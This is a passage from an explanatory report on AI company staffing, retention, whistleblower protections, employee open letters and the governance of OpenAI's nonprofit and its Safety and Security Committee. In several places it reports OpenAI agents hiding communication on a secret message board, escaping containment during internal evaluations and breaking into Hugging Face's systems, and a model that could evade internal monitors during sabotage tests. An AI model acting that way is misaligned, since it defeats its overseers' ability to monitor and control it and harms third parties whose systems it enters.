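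When researchers move between companies, the leading company's advantage tends to shrink and rivals tend to learn more about each other's capabilities. Both effects can raise the risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a company that can't keep its methods to itself would also find it harder to get so far ahead that its insiders could seize power.

Recruiting can also shift concern about safety from one company to another. Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher, joined Anthropic in May 2024, after he and the other leader of OpenAI's superalignment team had left OpenAI. If the most worried people all gather at the company they think is most careful, the other companies will have fewer people who object to a dangerous decision. Gathering there is good for safety if that company builds superintelligence, but could be bad if another company does.

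### Which companies keep their researchers

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) and the data company Zeki have both used public career data to compare the developers. SignalFire measured how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. Zeki, whose figures Nolan reports, compared how many people each company hired with how many left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
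|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or out of date, and counted all employees, not just researchers. Its Meta figure is for the whole company. The Anthropic employees had joined when the company was small, between 2021 and early 2023 according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. DeepMind's good result predates its losses of 2026.

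Zeki's data are newer and more relevant. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, though they too depend on public information. But the ratio of hires to departures depends on growth as well as retention. If two companies each start with 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, the one that doubles in size must hire 110 people, a ratio of 11 to 1, while the one that grows by 10% must hire only 20, a ratio of 2 to 1. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27%, so part of the gap in the table comes from growth.

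The change at DeepMind is harder to explain away because its ratio was about 12 to 1 in 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Some of this imbalance would exist even if employees at a large company and a small one were equally likely to leave, because the large company has more employees.

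There are no comparable figures for how many people work on safety. The companies don't regularly publish them, and a count would depend on whether it included people who, say, block abusive requests to a chatbot. In one of the few public estimates, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and was down to about 16. That estimate is now more than two years old. Figures for recruiting staff are easier to find. SignalFire (2026) puts human resources and recruiting at 9.2% of staff across six frontier developers.

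### Do researchers follow the mission, the money or the computers?

All three clearly matter, but the evidence doesn't show which matters most. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale, frustration about Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some also disliked the change from open-ended research to building products. Zuckerberg reportedly promised recruits they wouldn't have to worry about getting enough computing power, which suggests he didn't expect money alone to persuade them.

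Anthropic offers the best evidence that a company's mission can keep researchers from leaving. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers in 2025, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Most of his staff stayed. But investors' valuation of Anthropic roughly tripled between March and September that year, so employees with shares also had a financial reason to stay. A fairer test would be whether people stay when the shares are falling, which hasn't yet happened at Anthropic.

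Researchers themselves may find it hard to separate these motives. A company with more money can buy more computers, which makes it more likely to lead, and people who care about safety may want to work there for that reason.

### Has hiring changed any company's safety practice?

No public case clearly shows that hiring a star researcher made a company safer. Anthropic already had a safety framework and a large alignment effort when Leike joined. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and it hired someone from Anthropic for the job. OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems the next summer, though nobody knows whether things would have gone worse without the appointment.

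In June 2026 Meta recruited safety experts as a group, hiring the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. By early October it was letting them go. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Stone blamed clashing work styles and said Meta's superintelligence group remained focused on safety and alignment. Hiring people quickly doesn't give them any say over what the company releases. Both sides may have been at fault, but Meta lost the team within a month of launching Muse, when it could have used their help.

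### Should a safety-minded researcher join?

The case for joining an AI company is that some safety work can only be done inside one. Employees can study models before release and see problems that outsiders will hear about months later, if at all. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even at a company that is rushing, about ten employees who took the risk seriously could achieve something by putting in place precautions that require few resources. One such precaution would have been for OpenAI to run its existing monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

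The main argument against safety researchers joining AI companies is that their work can speed up the race. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly as a step towards alignment. It later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Christiano has argued that the work was worth doing and sped up AI only modestly, but others think it did more harm than that. Well-known safety researchers also make a company look more trustworthy, whether or not its executives listen to them. And employees with valuable shares have a financial reason to decide that the risk is acceptable.

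A top researcher who refuses to join a reckless company probably slows it down at least a little. Companies offer such researchers $100 million because they think almost nobody else can do the same work. People who join often say that someone less careful would take the job if they refused. That may be true of an ordinary engineering post, but it is a weak justification for a top researcher.

The choice therefore depends a lot on the job. Joining a safety team that can delay a release is much easier to defend than making models more capable and hoping to have influence later. Before accepting, a researcher could ask when the team last changed a decision, and what happened to the people who insisted on it. It would also help to write down conditions for leaving, as Saunders recommends for companies, because it will be harder to think clearly about them once the researcher's shares are worth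 a lot.

### What automated AI research does to demand

The companies are trying to automate AI research while paying more than ever for researchers. The two can be consistent, because automating most of the work makes the people who do the rest more valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with ten spent choosing experiments and 90 carrying them out. An exceptional researcher who can choose in eight days shortens the project by 2%. If AI does the other 90 days' work in nine, the project takes 19 days, and saving the same two days shortens it by more than 10%.

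That lasts only until AI can choose the experiments too. A company might then need people mainly to set its aims and check the results, and it might be tempted to spend less time checking. Anthropic is counting on getting close to that point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as AI that improves itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

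Junior staff may lose out much sooner. SignalFire's 2026 figures show that hiring of new graduates at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, has fallen by about 65% since 2019. Experienced researchers started as junior ones, so if the AI developers also hire fewer graduates, fewer people will learn to judge an AI system's research.

Automating research could also change how know-how spreads. Today researchers carry much of it in their heads and can take it to another company. If AI systems do most of the research, more of the know-how will be in models and records that employees can't legally take with them. Rivals would then learn less by hiring, and a company that got ahead might stay ahead longer.

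## Can employees hold their company to its promises?

Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company is following its own safety policy, but some of its employees can. If they think the company is breaking a promise, they can leave, object internally or tell outsiders. The economist Albert Hirschman compared such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He observed that the people who care most about an organisation's failings tend to leave first, and that those who remain are less likely to complain. Loyalty can persuade critics to stay, but it can also discourage them from speaking up.

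### What each choice costs

Resigning in protest costs an AI researcher more as the company's value rises. AI companies pay researchers largely in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them gradually. Suppose someone receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after one. They give up the unvested three quarters, worth $3 million, or $9 million if the company's value has tripled.

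Even vested shares can give the company some power over people who leave. A private company usually decides when staff can sell their shares, and it organises the sales, so a former employee who criticises it may worry about being left out of the next sale.

An employee who objects internally keeps their shares but may lose their job. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and those colleagues may now hesitate to raise concerns. Employees on work visas risk even more, since they may have to leave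 the country if they lose their jobs.

Employees who want to speak outside the company usually have to work out what a confidentiality agreement allows. Companies have good reasons for these agreements, because a researcher who published a model's design could help a rival or a thief. But the same agreement may cover a test result that the public would want to know about.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

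OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had in November 2023, when they used it to support their chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and they got nearly all they wanted.

The staff had several possible motives. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees thought the directors were about to destroy the company. The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale was in doubt without Altman and went ahead after he returned.

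This doesn't prove that people signed for the money. Someone who believed in OpenAI's mission and expected the company to collapse would have signed too. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. If so, the threat to leave was partly a bluff, but the directors couldn't risk testing it.

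Altman's employees hadn't seen the evidence against him, and they demanded his return without asking for an investigation first.

### Safety researchers at OpenAI

A few OpenAI researchers had more limited success by objecting internally. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model at its "Critical" risk level, meaning one that could endanger humanity. Saunders recalls a senior executive asking him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the High or Critical level unless it could reduce the risk, and the company agreed.

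But the chief executive could still overrule the internal advisory group. Saunders eventually resigned, and he writes that "many or all" of the people who had spoken up in that discussion also left. This is the problem Hirschman described. The researchers had improved the written policy, but fewer of them remained to notice if the company ignored it.

Departing staff then discovered that OpenAI wanted them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. Saunders says OpenAI kept the terms secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. He points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used the agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

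Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within about a week of the first report, the company released former employees from the terms.

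OpenAI probably gave in quickly because the demand was specific, easy to meet and almost impossible to argue against in public. It also mattered to employees with no particular interest in AI safety, since any of them might leave one day and want to keep their shares. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said former staff were free to raise safety concerns.

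### A Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did, according to the New York Post (2024), and The Hill reports that six signed anonymously. They asked companies to:

1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
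3. support a culture of open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It had already dropped its non-disparagement terms, and that October it published a policy on raising concerns. The fourth request has made the least progress, and even most of the legislation that followed leaves it out. The letter may have influenced lawmakers more than companies. The signatories had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. The main federal proposal is meant to fix this.

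### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

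Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of hyping the company for profit. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so he had little to gain there either.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. So his resignation is good evidence of what a well-informed employee feared, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

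Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, stayed and publicly agreed with him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Anthropic evidently lets its staff say alarming things in public, which is to its credit. Speaking out like this would have been much riskier for someone leaving OpenAI in early 2024.

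Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes this remark and notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. He published that plan, his first essay on pacing the frontier, four days after the resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei had other reasons to speak, since OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings a few days earlier.

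The resignation also largely motivated an AI safety bill that senators from both parties began working on, according to Semafor's sources, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

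Coxon's posts had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned earlier in the year, warning that the world was in peril. Sharma had a more senior safety role than Coxon, but he didn't name any decision he wanted Anthropic to change.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

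The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In 2024 nearly half the signatories had hidden their names, but two years later staff could sign openly alongside their bosses.

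A letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who has signed it. It may even help him, since he can cite his own employees when he asks for rules that would also bind his rivals. The request can still be a good one, because if companies find it hard to slow down alone, they need a way to check that others are slowing down too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that he wanted companies to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

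The letter probably made it easier for the companies' leaders to back slower progress that September, but the Hugging Face break-in may have done more to change their minds. The White House accord later that month did not cover the pace of development.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws try to make speaking up less risky by forbidding employers to punish employees for certain reports. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which includes such protections, took effect in January 2026. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. The US Congress has considered an *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

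| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that count | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | A violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
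| Whom they may tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate | The company or a regulator, and in some cases the public | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, the US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Remedy | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Remedies and compensation under national law, with penalties for retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

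SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only certain causes, such as a model evading its developer's control. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

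Suppose someone at OpenAI had gone to the authorities in June 2026, after staff traced suspicious activity to the agents' secret message board but before the agents reached Hugging Face. SB 53 might not have protected an ordinary engineer, because it covers only people whose work involves safety incidents. Even a safety researcher might have struggled to show that a message board threatened 50 lives.

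The researcher would have a better chance by reporting a broken promise, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and breaking one can violate the law. This gives some employees a way to hold the company to its word, but they will have little to report if the framework is full of terms like "may" and "where appropriate".

The federal bill would protect more people and would not require a danger on the scale of 50 deaths. Its weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial. A court might have accepted the June review by OpenAI's on-call staff as an appropriate response, at least until the agents got out.

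The remedies may also be too small for AI researchers. Someone earning $500,000 a year who was out of work for a year could get $1 million in double back pay, but might have lost several million dollars in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on such shares is unsettled, and they want the bill to cover them explicitly. They also want it to protect visa status and to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The bill's existing useful provisions include barring employers from enforcing non-disclosure agreements against protected reports or forcing disputes into private arbitration.

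The EU rules give the most protection to people who go public. They apply if earlier reports brought no appropriate action within the set time, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. In a dispute over retaliation, the employer has to show that it acted for another reason. But most frontier researchers work in California, and an American engineer can't easily rely on a European country's employment law. Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU, although British law also protects workers who report dangers to health or safety.

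Coxon would have had little protection under any of these rules. He was a pretraining researcher, he didn't allege a violation, and he told the public instead of an official.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, and were still urging Congress to pass such protections in August. Congress could also weaken protections for employees in California. A draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that included SB 53's protections, employees would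 depend on whatever replaced them.

### Companies' own whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the six other developers it assessed had published theirs in full, though some may have done so since. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers treats publishing the policy as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and Meta refused.

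A published policy lets outsiders check who investigates a complaint about the chief executive and whether contractors can file complaints. Employees can also read it before they have a problem, without asking a manager for a copy.

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously, though it doesn't require publication. The company must update the employee each month and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's directors had no such source of information in 2023. But directors could still wait up to three months for a report, and the agents' escape took only a few weeks from the first warnings to the break-in.

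Rosenbacke and colleagues want stronger protection for people who object from inside a company. Their model is the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They would have an outside supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision, so that a junior employee could object without being publicly identified. An AI company might reasonably worry that someone would stop a valuable run for a bad reason. It could limit the damage by keeping each pause short unless a second person agreed to extend it.

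### When staff power is a check on the chief executive

Google offers the most useful precedent for staff who disagree with their leaders. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google gave in, deciding not to renew the contract and promising not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped the weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

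Google could give up Maven without much effect on anyone's shares, but stopping a frontier model could hurt the finances of the employees who would have to demand it. Staff are therefore a better check on secrecy, unfair contracts and particular uses of AI than on the overall speed of development. When a chief executive promises growth and the board wants caution, employees with valuable shares have a strong reason to side with the chief executive, as most OpenAI employees did in 2023.

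Employees could still act as a check on their company's speed if they agreed beforehand on what would make them refuse to work, such as the company training past one of its own thresholds without the promised safeguards. They would need enough people the company couldn't quickly replace, and those people will be harder to find as AI does more of the research. A single employee can do less by threatening to leave, but may know something that a person with real authority doesn't. An OpenAI employee might have achieved more by telling a director about the message board in June 2026 than a thousand signatures did the following month.

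## Can OpenAI's nonprofit stop the company it controls?

An OpenAI employee worried about the company's agents in June 2026 could have gone to Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee can halt a model's release even if the chief executive objects. On paper, few people outside an AI company's management have as much power over it as Kolter does, but his committee's power is narrower than the nonprofit's original control of OpenAI.

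### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and donations didn't cover the computing power OpenAI's researchers wanted, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. It capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

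In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were already examining OpenAI's plans to restructure. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on October 28, 2025.

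The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can halt releases |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
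| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Who would govern AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how valuable AI becomes. If OpenAI turns into an ordinary large company, 26% is worth far more than 2% plus some profits above very high caps. But if its AI ends up doing much of the world's work, the nonprofit will have given up profits above the caps that could have been enormous. The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

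### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both set conditions for not opposing the recapitalisation, and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details California's terms.

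The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. Investors could therefore remove a director for being too cautious, though with difficulty, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

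On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation is a stockholder, so this seems to rule out its financial interest too. On other questions, the directors can balance the mission against profit. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security questions. Releasing a model clearly is one, but starting a much larger training run or lobbying against a safety law is less obviously one.

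The SSC oversees safety in how models are developed and deployed. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

The California terms mention halting a release but not a training run or a model's use inside the company. The approval right may cover those too, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board document that defines the SSC's powers. Power over internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal evaluations, when there was no release to halt.

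The terms on independence are weaker than they sound. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any interest that could compromise their judgement. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and within a year of the recapitalisation, at least one other Foundation director must also be off it.

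The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The attorney general can't veto these changes but would have time to ask a court to block them. Neither California nor Delaware gets notice that OpenAI is about to release a dangerous model.

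The California memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. But the Foundation keeps its control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. Directors who gave them up to please investors would probably be breaching their duty to the mission, but someone would have to sue to enforce that duty.

### If Altman and the SSC disagreed

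Suppose Sam Altman wants to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws, but the SSC thinks the model's safeguards are too weak.

OpenAI's internal reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, would first recommend safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to reject that advice, so Altman could still approve the release.

The SSC could then halt it. The committee wouldn't have to show that Altman had broken any rule, and nothing in the published terms lets the company's board overrule the committee. If Altman released the model anyway, the company would presumably breach its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could go to court or replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman, so he would have little reason to let the dispute get that far.

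A chief executive who wanted to get around the SSC would do better to work through the Foundation's board, since the SSC is one of its committees. Boards can normally change who sits on their committees, and the memorandum requires notice to California of changes to the SSC's authority but not to its membership. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. They could try to replace the members who objected, as long as the committee's chair was not on the company's board. Doing that during a dispute would look terrible and invite a lawsuit, which provides some protection.

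The SSC's power should also be easier to use than the OpenAI directors' power to dismiss the CEO. When they dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, but few employees would resign because a launch was delayed by a month.

A bigger problem is that the SSC might not know there was anything to stop. It relies on the company for its evidence, and someone could leave out or misread a warning at any stage between the engineers who run the tests and the committee. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get. That helps only if the directors are well informed, and in July 2026 even the people leading OpenAI's response to its agents' misbehaviour didn't know about the agents' message board.

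The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain those agents. In an update on OpenAI's compliance with its agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors, but Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee covers "the entire spectrum of safety". UNB reports that this ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health.

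The company must lend the Foundation staff free of charge if the Foundation reasonably needs them, so the SSC may have more help than outsiders can see. But borrowed employees would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they would later return to. A few engineers who worked only for the SSC and could look at test results directly would solve much of this problem, and the Foundation could easily afford them.

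### Has the SSC stopped a release?

The SSC has delayed releases but, as far as outsiders know, has never blocked one that Altman was determined to make. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that the committee had held up other models by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence than most AI companies can offer, because the committee has used its power. But the company complied with both requests, so these cases don't show what would happen if it refused. OpenAI has not said which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why.

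The committee has become more independent since OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when Kolter took over as chair. By February 2025, the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved", according to OpenAI (2025).

The SSC exists to check decisions like the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and now judged them sufficient. It released the model two days later.

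In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed security restrictions much better than the previous model, and defenders could use it to find flaws before attackers did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The SSC may have weighed these benefits and risks carefully and agreed to the release, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in either announcement, so the public can't tell whether it did.

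### Overlapping boards and the Foundation's money

Directors who serve on both boards owe the Foundation loyalty to its mission, but on most matters they must also consider the company's investors. They take required annual training on keeping these duties separate. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies nonprofits, doubts that separating them is easy. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she told Stokel-Walker.

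Six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the company's first year under the agreements, points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares.

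Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that depends on OpenAI's models would suffer if they were unsafe, so its chief executive might welcome a delay. Someone who owns shares in a supplier gains when OpenAI grows faster and buys more.

The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain estimated that the Foundation's stake was worth roughly $190 billion after OpenAI raised more money in March 2026. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice the minimum it planned to spend on its charitable work in the year starting that March.

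The nonprofit's right to extra shares adds to this pressure, because it pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so the shares that existed then would have to reach a total value of about $5 trillion. The SSC's members are supposed to ignore all of this. But a director could sincerely believe that the money would cure diseases, and conclude that a small risk was worth taking.

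Directors who sit on both boards learn more about the company, which is an advantage because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about it. But Kolter's arrangement looks better because he gets the same information without owing anything to investors. The Foundation could offer this arrangement to more than two directors.

### Paul Christiano joins the SSC

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director with this arrangement. He serves on the SSC and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on testing AI models for the US government. He kept a government advisory post but withdrew from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI, so the government lost some of his expertise.

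OpenAI's critics noted that his appointment fulfilled the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline, and that it came during an outcry over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may well have wanted the good publicity, but it could have got that by appointing someone much less likely to cause trouble.

Christiano, a new director, explicitly included OpenAI when he warned that the industry was not doing enough to reduce the risk. He expects that if anyone builds superintelligence without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it and most could die. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

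The SSC itself does badly by that standard, since outsiders can't verify when it has acted or what it was told. Its explicit power over releases is also poorly suited to the danger that worries Christiano most. He thinks that once AI can do all of the research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than roughly the past nine years. Much of that progress would happen inside the company, before there was any release to review.

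Christiano has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board. The Safety and Security Committee had four members in late 2025. If he joined without replacing anyone, it now has five, three of whom also sit on the company's board. He can't stop a release alone, but he can recognise a weak safety argument, and people would notice if he resigned in protest.

### Musk v. Altman

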